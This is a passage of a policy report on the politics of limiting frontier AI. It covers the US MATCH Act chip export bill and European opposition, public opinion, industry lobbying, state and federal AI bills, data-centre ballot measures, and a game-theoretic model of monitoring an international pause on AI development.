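The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would turn American pressure on allied suppliers into law. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced it in April 2026 with ten cosponsors, five of them Democrats. The bill defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that makes the relevant equipment and is not on a list of adversaries, so a country can qualify without agreeing to anything.

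| Time after enactment | What the bill, as introduced, requires |
|---|---|
| 60 days | American agencies list the equipment and the Chinese and other adversary plants that the act covers |
| 90 days | They tell Congress which allies have not adopted matching controls |
| 150 days | They certify that every allied supplier has matching controls, or name those that do not and extend American rules to them |
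| Up to 240 days | The deadline if agencies use a single waiver, available only if allies are already taking verifiable steps |
| 5 years | The act expires |

An ally would pass the test by blocking exports of the listed machines to the whole of China and refusing licences to supply or service the listed plants. Other controls would count if they had the same practical effect. If an ally failed, the United States would claim authority over the ally's machines, restrict the American parts inside them, or both. The bill counts any amount of controlled American content. The United States could drop its rules once an ally complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days if the ally later weakened its own.

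The bill's supporters reasonably argue that a control that binds American toolmakers but not their rivals costs American companies sales and still lets China buy the machines. Senator Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who backs the bill, says that the equipment helps China modernise its military and that the bill would apply controls uniformly (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The bill would also limit the executive's power to relax controls by itself, as it did with the H200. The bill would have less effect if allied controls already worked as well as the Europeans say they do.

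Legislators have softened the text. They removed a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). They also replaced a ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement to get American permission (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### Dutch opposition

ASML has the most to lose. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 percent of its sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. These figures come from Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, in China's state-run *Global Times*, which has an interest in the dispute but took the numbers from ASML's annual report and Reuters.

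The Dutch government began lobbying against the bill in June 2026. On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that, if Congress passed it, the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce it. The next day ten members of parliament proposed a motion urging the government to press the European Commission for a public rejection, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

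Sjoerdsma raised the matter at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed him. Germany had an industrial interest too, because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", and several ministers raised the issue with the American trade representative, who joined by video. According to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls had no leaks and offered deeper coordination.

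On December 2 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the US MATCH Act "extremely unwise". Beside him in Paris, Emmanuel Macron urged European solidarity with member states under economic pressure. France's trade minister said all EU instruments remained available but the government would not react impulsively. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was preparing for a confrontation.

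### The fate of the bill

The MATCH Act's sponsors tried to avoid a separate vote. In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add it to the annual defence act along with two other chip bills, a step Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Of those two, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it can pass despite objections that might stop it as a separate bill. Sjoerdsma's priority was therefore to get the MATCH Act removed.

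A scandal then made the bills more popular. Members of Congress were investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and whether an undisclosed relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had affected the company's conduct. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. By November 24, Republicans were discussing tighter controls that might win enough votes to override a veto, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to keep a similar measure out of the defence act. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote that measure, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

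On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described him as the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed. Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the new year. Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington for two days of talks. As of December 8, Congress had not passed the defence act and could still remove the MATCH Act from it.

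### Agreed or imposed

The European complaint about the MATCH Act, like that of India and other excluded states about ACTA, was about who wrote the rules. The Dutch already restrict ASML's exports, and Šefčovič said the EU shared the aim of preventing the misuse of dangerous technology. David Martin likewise shared ACTA's aim but recommended rejecting it. Opponents who share a rule's purpose are harder to dismiss, and a different procedure is more likely to satisfy them.

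The European Parliament could veto ACTA, but no European body has a vote on the MATCH Act. The Dutch parliament can pass a motion against the act, which would not bind Congress. ASML could not ignore the act, because its machines depend on American technology. The Netherlands can lobby Congress, ask the administration not to enforce the act, or retaliate with the rest of the EU.

The opposition is also much narrower. ACTA brought tens of thousands of people into the streets because they feared limits on what they could do online, whereas the MATCH Act would directly hurt a few companies and the regions that depend on them. As Olson would expect, those companies and their governments have kept lobbying for months, which would be hard for a crowd, but they have no large group of American voters behind them. Public attention in the United States has helped the bill because people heard about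 smuggling and a foreign rival, not a threat to their own internet use.

### What the controls have achieved

The gap between American and Chinese models is the result that matters most to governments, but it is a poor measure of how well the controls work. The best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones. Critics can argue that four years of restrictions achieved very little, and supporters that China would otherwise have caught up.

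The gap cannot settle this, because a short lag can occur despite a severe shortage of compute. Suppose two developers know the same methods, and one is six months behind only because it has less compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the low end of Barnett's range, that developer has about 58 percent of the leader's compute. If they improve sixtyfold a year, the high end, it has only about 13 percent. A short lag can also have other causes, such as less money or copying methods that others have already tested.

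Smuggling estimates relate more directly to the controls themselves. The estimate that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 shows that people broke the controls on a large scale and that Chinese buyers badly wanted chips they could not get legally. It does not show how many sales the controls prevented. Investigators find only some of the smuggling, so a rise in known cases may reflect better policing. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but insisted that Nvidia had followed the rules. Because Nvidia sells the chips, he had reason to admit a widely known problem and blame others for it.

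The Megaspeed case suggests that slow enforcement is as serious a weakness as the law's scope. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and inspected its premises with Singaporean officials in June 2025, but did not blacklist it until November 23, 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports the treasury secretary's statement that his department, State and Defense had pressed Commerce to act for months. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). We cannot tell from one case, now the subject of a political fight, how the bureau handles the rest.

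Chinese chip output is even harder to interpret. In an early sign that the equipment controls hurt, CSIS found a company that reported stalled operations because it could not get "bottleneck equipment". SMIC's growing revenue is a poor guide. The number of working AI chips China makes would be a better one, but it could not show what caused a rise. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and the controls may also have helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest foreign competitor. Huang has made this argument for years, and Nvidia would profit if Washington accepted it.

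ASML's accounts show what export controls cost an ally and how much equipment still reaches China legally. They also show why the fight over servicing is so intense. A ban on new machines leaves China with the ones it has already bought, but these gradually become less useful if nobody repairs or updates them. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, a quarter of its sales.

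### An order to withdraw two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order issued that month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, nevertheless described the result as a licensing system in practice.

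The government needed no new law or treaty for this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it broad authority and exempts its decisions from the usual public comment requirement and the usual route to court review. Under SOPA, a judge would have had to approve each order to block a site. The bill's opponents also had months to organise, whereas Anthropic's models were gone before a comparable campaign could have begun.

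The order was effective because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on servers it can switch off. It would have achieved little against a Chinese developer, or against a model whose weights were already public. It also restricted the release of finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. In November the bureau deleted the export category for model weights that the diffusion rule had created, so a future order could not rely on it.

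Speed is a risk here too, because an agency that can act this quickly can also favour one company over another. In November The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. This secrecy could become a grievance, as ACTA's did, if the public came to care about the models the government withheld.

### Whether the coalition is holding

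Supporters of the controls can point to the concessions China has made to loosen them. In 2025 it suspended its rare-earth controls in return for a pause in a single American rule. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad and bought smuggled ones, which they would have less reason to do if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. The Netherlands joined under pressure in 2023 and has since tightened its controls. Even when Šefčovič protested in November 2026, he offered to coordinate more closely. A few states that controlled the supply of essential machines put these controls in place without a treaty or a parliament's consent, and without persuading most of the world.

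Critics can point out that each step has required more force. The United States gave its allies time in 2023 and offered them exemptions in 2024. In 2025 it tried to ration chips to most of the world, then abandoned the plan. By 2026 Congress was considering a bill that combined a deadline with a threat. The Dutch foreign minister signed a joint declaration on export-control consultations in Beijing five days before EU ministers discussed the bill. Every threat also gives ASML and its Japanese counterparts a reason to design American parts out of their machines. That might take many years, but if they succeeded, the foreign direct product rule would lose much of its reach.

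The evidence that the controls have hurt China is stronger than the evidence that the coalition is breaking up, which so far consists mostly of speeches, motions and diplomatic visits. Governments often complain about a rule and still obey it. The critics would have much better evidence if the Netherlands relaxed its own licensing or ASML built a machine without American technology. If Congress passes the MATCH Act by the end of December with its timetable intact, the United States will have to judge its allies' controls by the end of May 2027.

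## Surveys, lobbying and votes on limiting AI

A rule that limited AI itself would restrict American developers as well as foreign chip buyers, so it would need support from legislators and voters who have had little reason to think about chips. The sides would differ from those in 2012, because some AI companies now ask for limits and much of the public wants technology companies restrained.

### Support for slowing down

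The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. Labow (2026) reported the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 percent of Republicans also thought the pace was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

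President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. In the same survey, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), just under half of adults rated competing with China as highly important, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Democrats have not benefited much, as 23 percent trusted them more on the issue, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

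Other polls found similar preferences with less careful questions. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 76 percent prioritised safety most and 12 percent innovation. That gap exaggerates the conflict between the two goals, because people had to pick one. When the AP-NORC interviewers let people rate each goal separately, about half called innovation highly important too. Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving companies incentives to outcompete the world. According to Gizmodo, nearly 60 percent chose helping workers, but the other option described companies that would "profit while eliminating jobs in the US", which few people would endorse.

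CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In October, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

This shows broad support for the aim of slowing down. But the AP-NORC question about pace included no drawbacks of going slower, such as more expensive services or a stronger China, and opponents of a compute rule would spend most of their money talking about drawbacks.

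### How much voters care

Few voters rank AI among their main concerns. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults between July 1 and 19 to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Less than 0.5 percent mentioned advances in computers or technology, while 28 percent named the government or poor leadership. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI may have answered "unemployment", but only 1 percent gave that answer. In a July voter survey published by Puck (2026), a news outlet, 2 percent chose AI as the top issue and another 2 percent as the second.

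In a poll by the magazine The Argument, a slightly higher share of voters, 6 percent, listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters in the poll thought AI could drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as important. The magazine's analysts argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that a crisis could change this quickly. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities just before the November elections.

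Legislators can therefore disappoint voters on AI without much risk for now. But these rankings don't reliably predict whether a protest could happen. Hardly anyone would have called website blocking the country's main problem in December 2011, but millions of people contacted Congress about it a month later.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has the clearest reason to oppose compute limits as Google opposed SOPA, because a cap on compute would limit its sales. Like SOPA's opponents, it has argued publicly about access and security. In January 2025 Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, attacked the Biden administration's diffusion rule as an attempt to control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The claim was largely misleading because the rule had exceptions for consumer products, but it shows that Nvidia expected fear of controls on ordinary computers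 to win support.

The security argument is better. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* in August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned the company about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. He argued that hackers and hostile states could also exploit a hidden way for a government to disable a chip. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American plan for encryption hardware that the authorities could unlock, which failed after researchers found flaws in it. Reber's argument is strong against a secret off-switch but much weaker against an openly documented location check, such as Nvidia's own.

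Google's other advantage was its audience, which Nvidia lacks. Nvidia sells mostly to companies, and few people would notice if a data centre could buy fewer of its chips. It is also an unpopular messenger at present. In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties attacked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings over chips that may have reached China through Megaspeed, and the Florida Republican Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expected many more hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

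### California's SB 1047

The developers had already fought one rule of this kind, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. It would also have required anyone running a large computing cluster to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model, and to be able to cut them off.

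OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator opposed the bill. Anthropic sought amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. Some opponents warned that software developers could go to prison, but that clause applied only to people who knowingly made false statements to the state, and Wiener later removed it. As in 2012, much of the opponents' influence came from a frightening interpretation that the text barely supported.

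Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This is the main technical weakness of any compute threshold, and opponents of a federal one will make the same argument. Industry did not need a blackout like the one against SOPA, because it had to persuade only Newsom. But exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

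### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, then took the dispute into the midterm campaign. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its largest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races.

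The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters wanted.

Sledge counted $50.7 million spent on all the primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores. After that, the money mostly avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used federal records to show that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him the companies had underestimated "how much the public despises the data center buildout". In South Carolina, Leading the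 Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Most Republicans whom either network backed lost in close races, but Democrats did well overall that night, so AI may have had little to do with it. It is safer to conclude that the industry's money did not deter candidates from taking up the subject. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

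In New York, advocates of safeguards spent nearly twice as much as their opponents because one large company shared their aim, which Olson's theory would not predict. This makes the politics of AI limits closer to Wilson's contest between organised rivals than to a lone campaigner rousing the public. Advocates of limits also depend on a company that the limits would regulate.

### The divided laboratories

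In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported him. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, frontier developers would have to assess risks and admit outside testers, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

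On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that developers could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable.

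Neither company defined its limit in chips. A perplexity limit would apply to the finished model, so inspectors would have to trust the developer or test the model. Rivals who don't trust each other would find a compute limit easier to check from outside. The companies may agree that limits are needed and still oppose a rule that reduces how many chips they can buy.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. The accusation is plausible, because rich companies can more easily afford safety audits and waiting periods, and a licensing system can keep newcomers out. Brockman's position is also open to suspicion, since he signed a call for limits the same year he helped fund the campaign for light regulation. But a waiting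 period would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the strong models it would delay. Sacks also serves a president who opposes a slowdown.

The companies' employees are harder to accuse of seeking regulatory capture, since many of them may own shares that a slowdown would make less valuable. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a cap on chips, and they are a small part of the industry's workforce, but no comparable group of studio employees asked Congress to weaken SOPA.

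### Overriding the states

Congress has spent more effort on whether states may regulate AI than on regulating it. In 2025 Republican leaders twice tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and neither attempt would have replaced those laws with a meaningful federal standard. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the first attempt from a budget bill. In December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the annual defence act was not the "best place" for the second. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

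President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Like the backers of SOPA, the supporters of the override kept pursuing the same goal after their proposal failed.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. It would have set federal safety rules and, for three years, overridden state laws on how companies develop models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society groups and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety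 but thought the override made it harmful as written.

House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were asking congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

### Three federal proposals

Three stronger proposals had appeared by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and his co-authors call the change on state laws a "remarkable shift" in what politicians will accept.

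| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Federal safety standards before internal or outside use |
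| Limits on development | None specified | None specified | Government may set bounds on growth in capabilities or on inputs |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a domestic compute rule. It would let the government require companies to respect limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is the easiest input to measure. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment.

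Schiff also sponsors the site-blocking DEFEND IP Act in the Senate, so he is now trying to regulate both of the control points this report compares. A coalition for limits on AI would have to get a measure past every veto point, whereas SOPA's opponents and the coalition that stopped the override of state AI laws in 2025 only had to block a measure.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters have expressed much clearer views on data centres than on AI models. On November 3, 2026, local measures in 10 states proposed restrictions on data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 measures, and voters sided against the data centres in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Winning candidates also took up the subject. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They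 Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that the Democratic senator-elect in Texas had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centres.

Four Ohio towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws about that much before cooling, so the limit, which the towns set for their own reasons, is near the size at which large training runs begin. Other towns banned data centres altogether.

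Their reasons were mostly local. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and others objected to noise and to water and land use. A voter who opposes a data centre in Piqua may accept one in Texas, and a company can move a project more easily than it can do without one. The measures would therefore slow construction without capping anyone's total compute.

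They are still the best evidence of how people behave when AI harms them in ways they can see. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a poll in which 72 percent of people opposed an AI data centre in their community, although AI ranked far below living costs as a national issue. A compute rule that promised fewer data centres would attract some of these voters, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

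### The parts in 2012 and now

| Part in 2012 | Who filled it | Nearest equivalent in a fight over compute |
|---|---|---|
| Backers of the rule | Film and music companies, which expected to gain sales | Safety groups, Anthropic and some employees; chip controls on China also have security backers |
| Companies facing the cost | Google and other platforms with huge audiences | Nvidia, with few direct users; cloud companies and AI developers, some of which want other limits |
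| Independent critics | Engineers and digital rights groups | Security specialists and the same groups, suspicious of both companies and surveillance |
| The public | Users who feared for the open internet | Voters who mostly want AI slower and object to data centres |

The public has changed sides more than any other group. Voters now tend to see technology companies as the source of the problem, so a company that asked its users to resist a compute rule would start at a disadvantage.

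TikTok tried to mobilize its users in March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to force its Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the United States. The app showed users a notice urging them to call their representatives, and the calls flooded congressional offices. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill that same day by 50 votes to none, and the full House passed it six days later by 352 to 65. Some legislators took the calls as proof that the app could manipulate its users. TikTok's reach alone did not stop the bill, because Congress distrusted the company. The law took effect in January 2025, but Trump then declined to enforce it, so the users' support may have helped TikTok later.

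Digital rights groups are unlikely to follow either side. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has criticised both the copyright industries and the technology companies, and its fear that others would want to use a site-blocking system applies equally to a meter inside a chip or an identity check for cloud customers. Such groups could, without contradicting themselves, support limits on the largest developers and oppose the monitoring that would enforce them. That would deprive the rule's backers of technically credible allies.

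### What could turn the public against a compute rule

People who want AI slowed might still oppose a chip cap, most obviously if it reduced their own access to AI. Nvidia's warning about gaming computers alarmed few people because few owners had anything to lose. If developers raised prices or cut off free users and blamed a cap, anyone who relied on an AI assistant would notice, just as Wikipedia's readers noticed its blackout. Developers could turn users against the cap without misleading them, because a strict cap could make AI services scarcer.

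Public concern about privacy could help either side. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63 percent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13 percent said it helps. This concern now favours limits, but it would favour opponents if they could describe the rule as government monitoring of computers, which would be partly true of chips that report their location. The exemption for small-scale computing that Sastry and colleagues recommended would answer much of this objection for now.

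The charge that a few companies would control AI may be the hardest to answer, because it appeals across parties. People on the right can object to a government-protected cartel, and people on the left to billionaires deciding who may build AI. Both groups were part of the coalition that defeated the override of state laws, and the 39 percent of adults who trust neither party on AI would be receptive. The charge would be strongest if Anthropic or OpenAI appeared to have written the rule, or if the government kept its decisions secret. Backers could weaken it by applying the rule to the leading companies first and publishing the tests every applicant must pass.

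The argument that China will win if the United States limits AI persuades legislators more than it persuades the public, which considers keeping AI under human control more important than competing with China. Limits that also covered Chinese developers would answer this argument, but the United States cannot impose them alone.

### Whether a blackout could happen again

Yochai Benkler, who led the study of the SOPA debate, returned to it ten years later in *Some Lessons Learned From The Fight Against SOPA/PIPA* (Benkler, 2022). He called the blackout a "massive citizens strike" and argued that it was powerful because it centred on Wikipedia, an essential service that its own editors govern and could decide to close. By January 20, on the count he cites, 205 members of Congress opposed the bills and 55 supported them. Benkler pointed out that no other internet service of that scale is run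 democratically. He argued that as companies control more of the internet, citizens are losing a source of power independent of business and the state. He expected protests by the companies' own employees to matter more as a result.

The Reddit protest of 2023 supports his argument. Volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 of the site's forums that June to protest against new charges for outside apps. The company told moderators it could replace them, most forums reopened, and the charges stayed. Reddit's administrators had agreed with its users when the site joined the 2012 blackout, and a strike against those administrators was much weaker. The large platforms' silence about site blocking in 2025 and 2026 also fits his argument. The employees' letter of July 2026 is the kind of protest he expected, although its signatories asked for something their chief executives largely came to support.

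But recent victories over the AI industry came without any platform's help. Representative Michael Baumgartner, the Washington Republican who also sponsored the MATCH Act, proposed the Protect American AI Act to exempt data centres from major environmental laws, and a House committee planned to consider it within two days. *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, describes how the group gathered more than 130 organisations against the bill in under 24 hours. The committee withdrew the bill hours after receiving their letter. Earthjustice is recounting its own success, and the bill also had Republican critics, so the letter may not be the only reason for the withdrawal. The campaigns against data centres and against overriding state laws also relied on existing organisations and local grievances instead of a blackout.

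Benkler's essay is therefore a better account of online protest than of public power in general. He wrote that online mobilisation works best alongside street protest. A strike by websites against a compute rule looks unlikely, since the one large user-governed service has little at stake in data-centre chips, and a strike led by companies would meet the same suspicion as TikTok did. The groups that can now organise opposition quickly are unions, environmental groups, child-safety campaigners and town residents, and most of them want AI companies to have less power. Backers of a compute rule could lose their support by letting those companies decide who gets the chips.

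## Models and precedents for an agreement on frontier AI

The coalition that controls chip exports restricts China without its consent. An agreement to limit frontier AI itself would have to bind both the United States and China, because a country that held back alone would give its rival time to catch up. No governments have negotiated such an agreement. The evidence on whether one could work comes from formal models of how rivals behave and from older agreements on weapons, trade and pollution.

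### Why rivals might keep a pause

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulated a race between a leading country and a follower six months behind. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when the calculation ignored the follower, but raised it from 80 to 97 percent when the follower was racing too, because the follower had time to catch up while both countries were building their most dangerous models. The 75 percent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but the reversal shows why advocates of limits want China included.

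Gan then asked whether the two countries would keep an agreement to pause, under which both would stop building more capable models but continue safety research. In arbitrary units, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances alone and nobody responds in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing regardless of what the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

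Monitoring can change this. The leader proposes how much of it to buy, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both countries pay, and each then chooses in secret whether to comply. If monitors catch one of them advancing in time, the other restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. The agreement has to pass two tests:

1. Cheating must not pay. A cheat gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 otherwise. If the chance of being caught is 32 percent, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying.
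2. Monitoring must be worth its price. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Gan assumes that enough monitoring to expect one discovery a month would cost each country 27, so neither would pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 discoveries a month.

Cooperation can therefore last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from choosing mutual restraint over racing. The condition is ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*. *T* is the payoff from successful cheating, *C* from mutual restraint and *R* from racing. *η* is the cost of monitoring, and *w* is the number of months within which a country can still respond in time. With Gan's payoffs, the left side is 0.383/*w*.

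### Why time runs out

A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but this contribution falls toward zero as the gap closes.

The 12-month window shrinks during the pause because Gan assumes that each country's stock of compute keeps doubling every six months. Neither country's models improve, so the gap between them looks unchanged, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap sooner. As the window shortens, the agreement requires more monitoring.

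| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter it | Within the 0.056 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The two sides of the condition are equal when the catch-up time is 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be possible until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up before everyone restarted. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not begin.

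In this model, monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would miss 68 percent of secret advances until it was too late, so the pause depends on each government calculating as Gan expects. A government that wanted no more than a 10 percent chance of being overtaken by a secret advance would need six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for.

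### What the model assumes

Gan chose most of the inputs as illustrations and says there is no evidence on how much the two governments value survival and strategic control. Changing one input at a time moves the end date considerably.

| Input | Main example | Alternative | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
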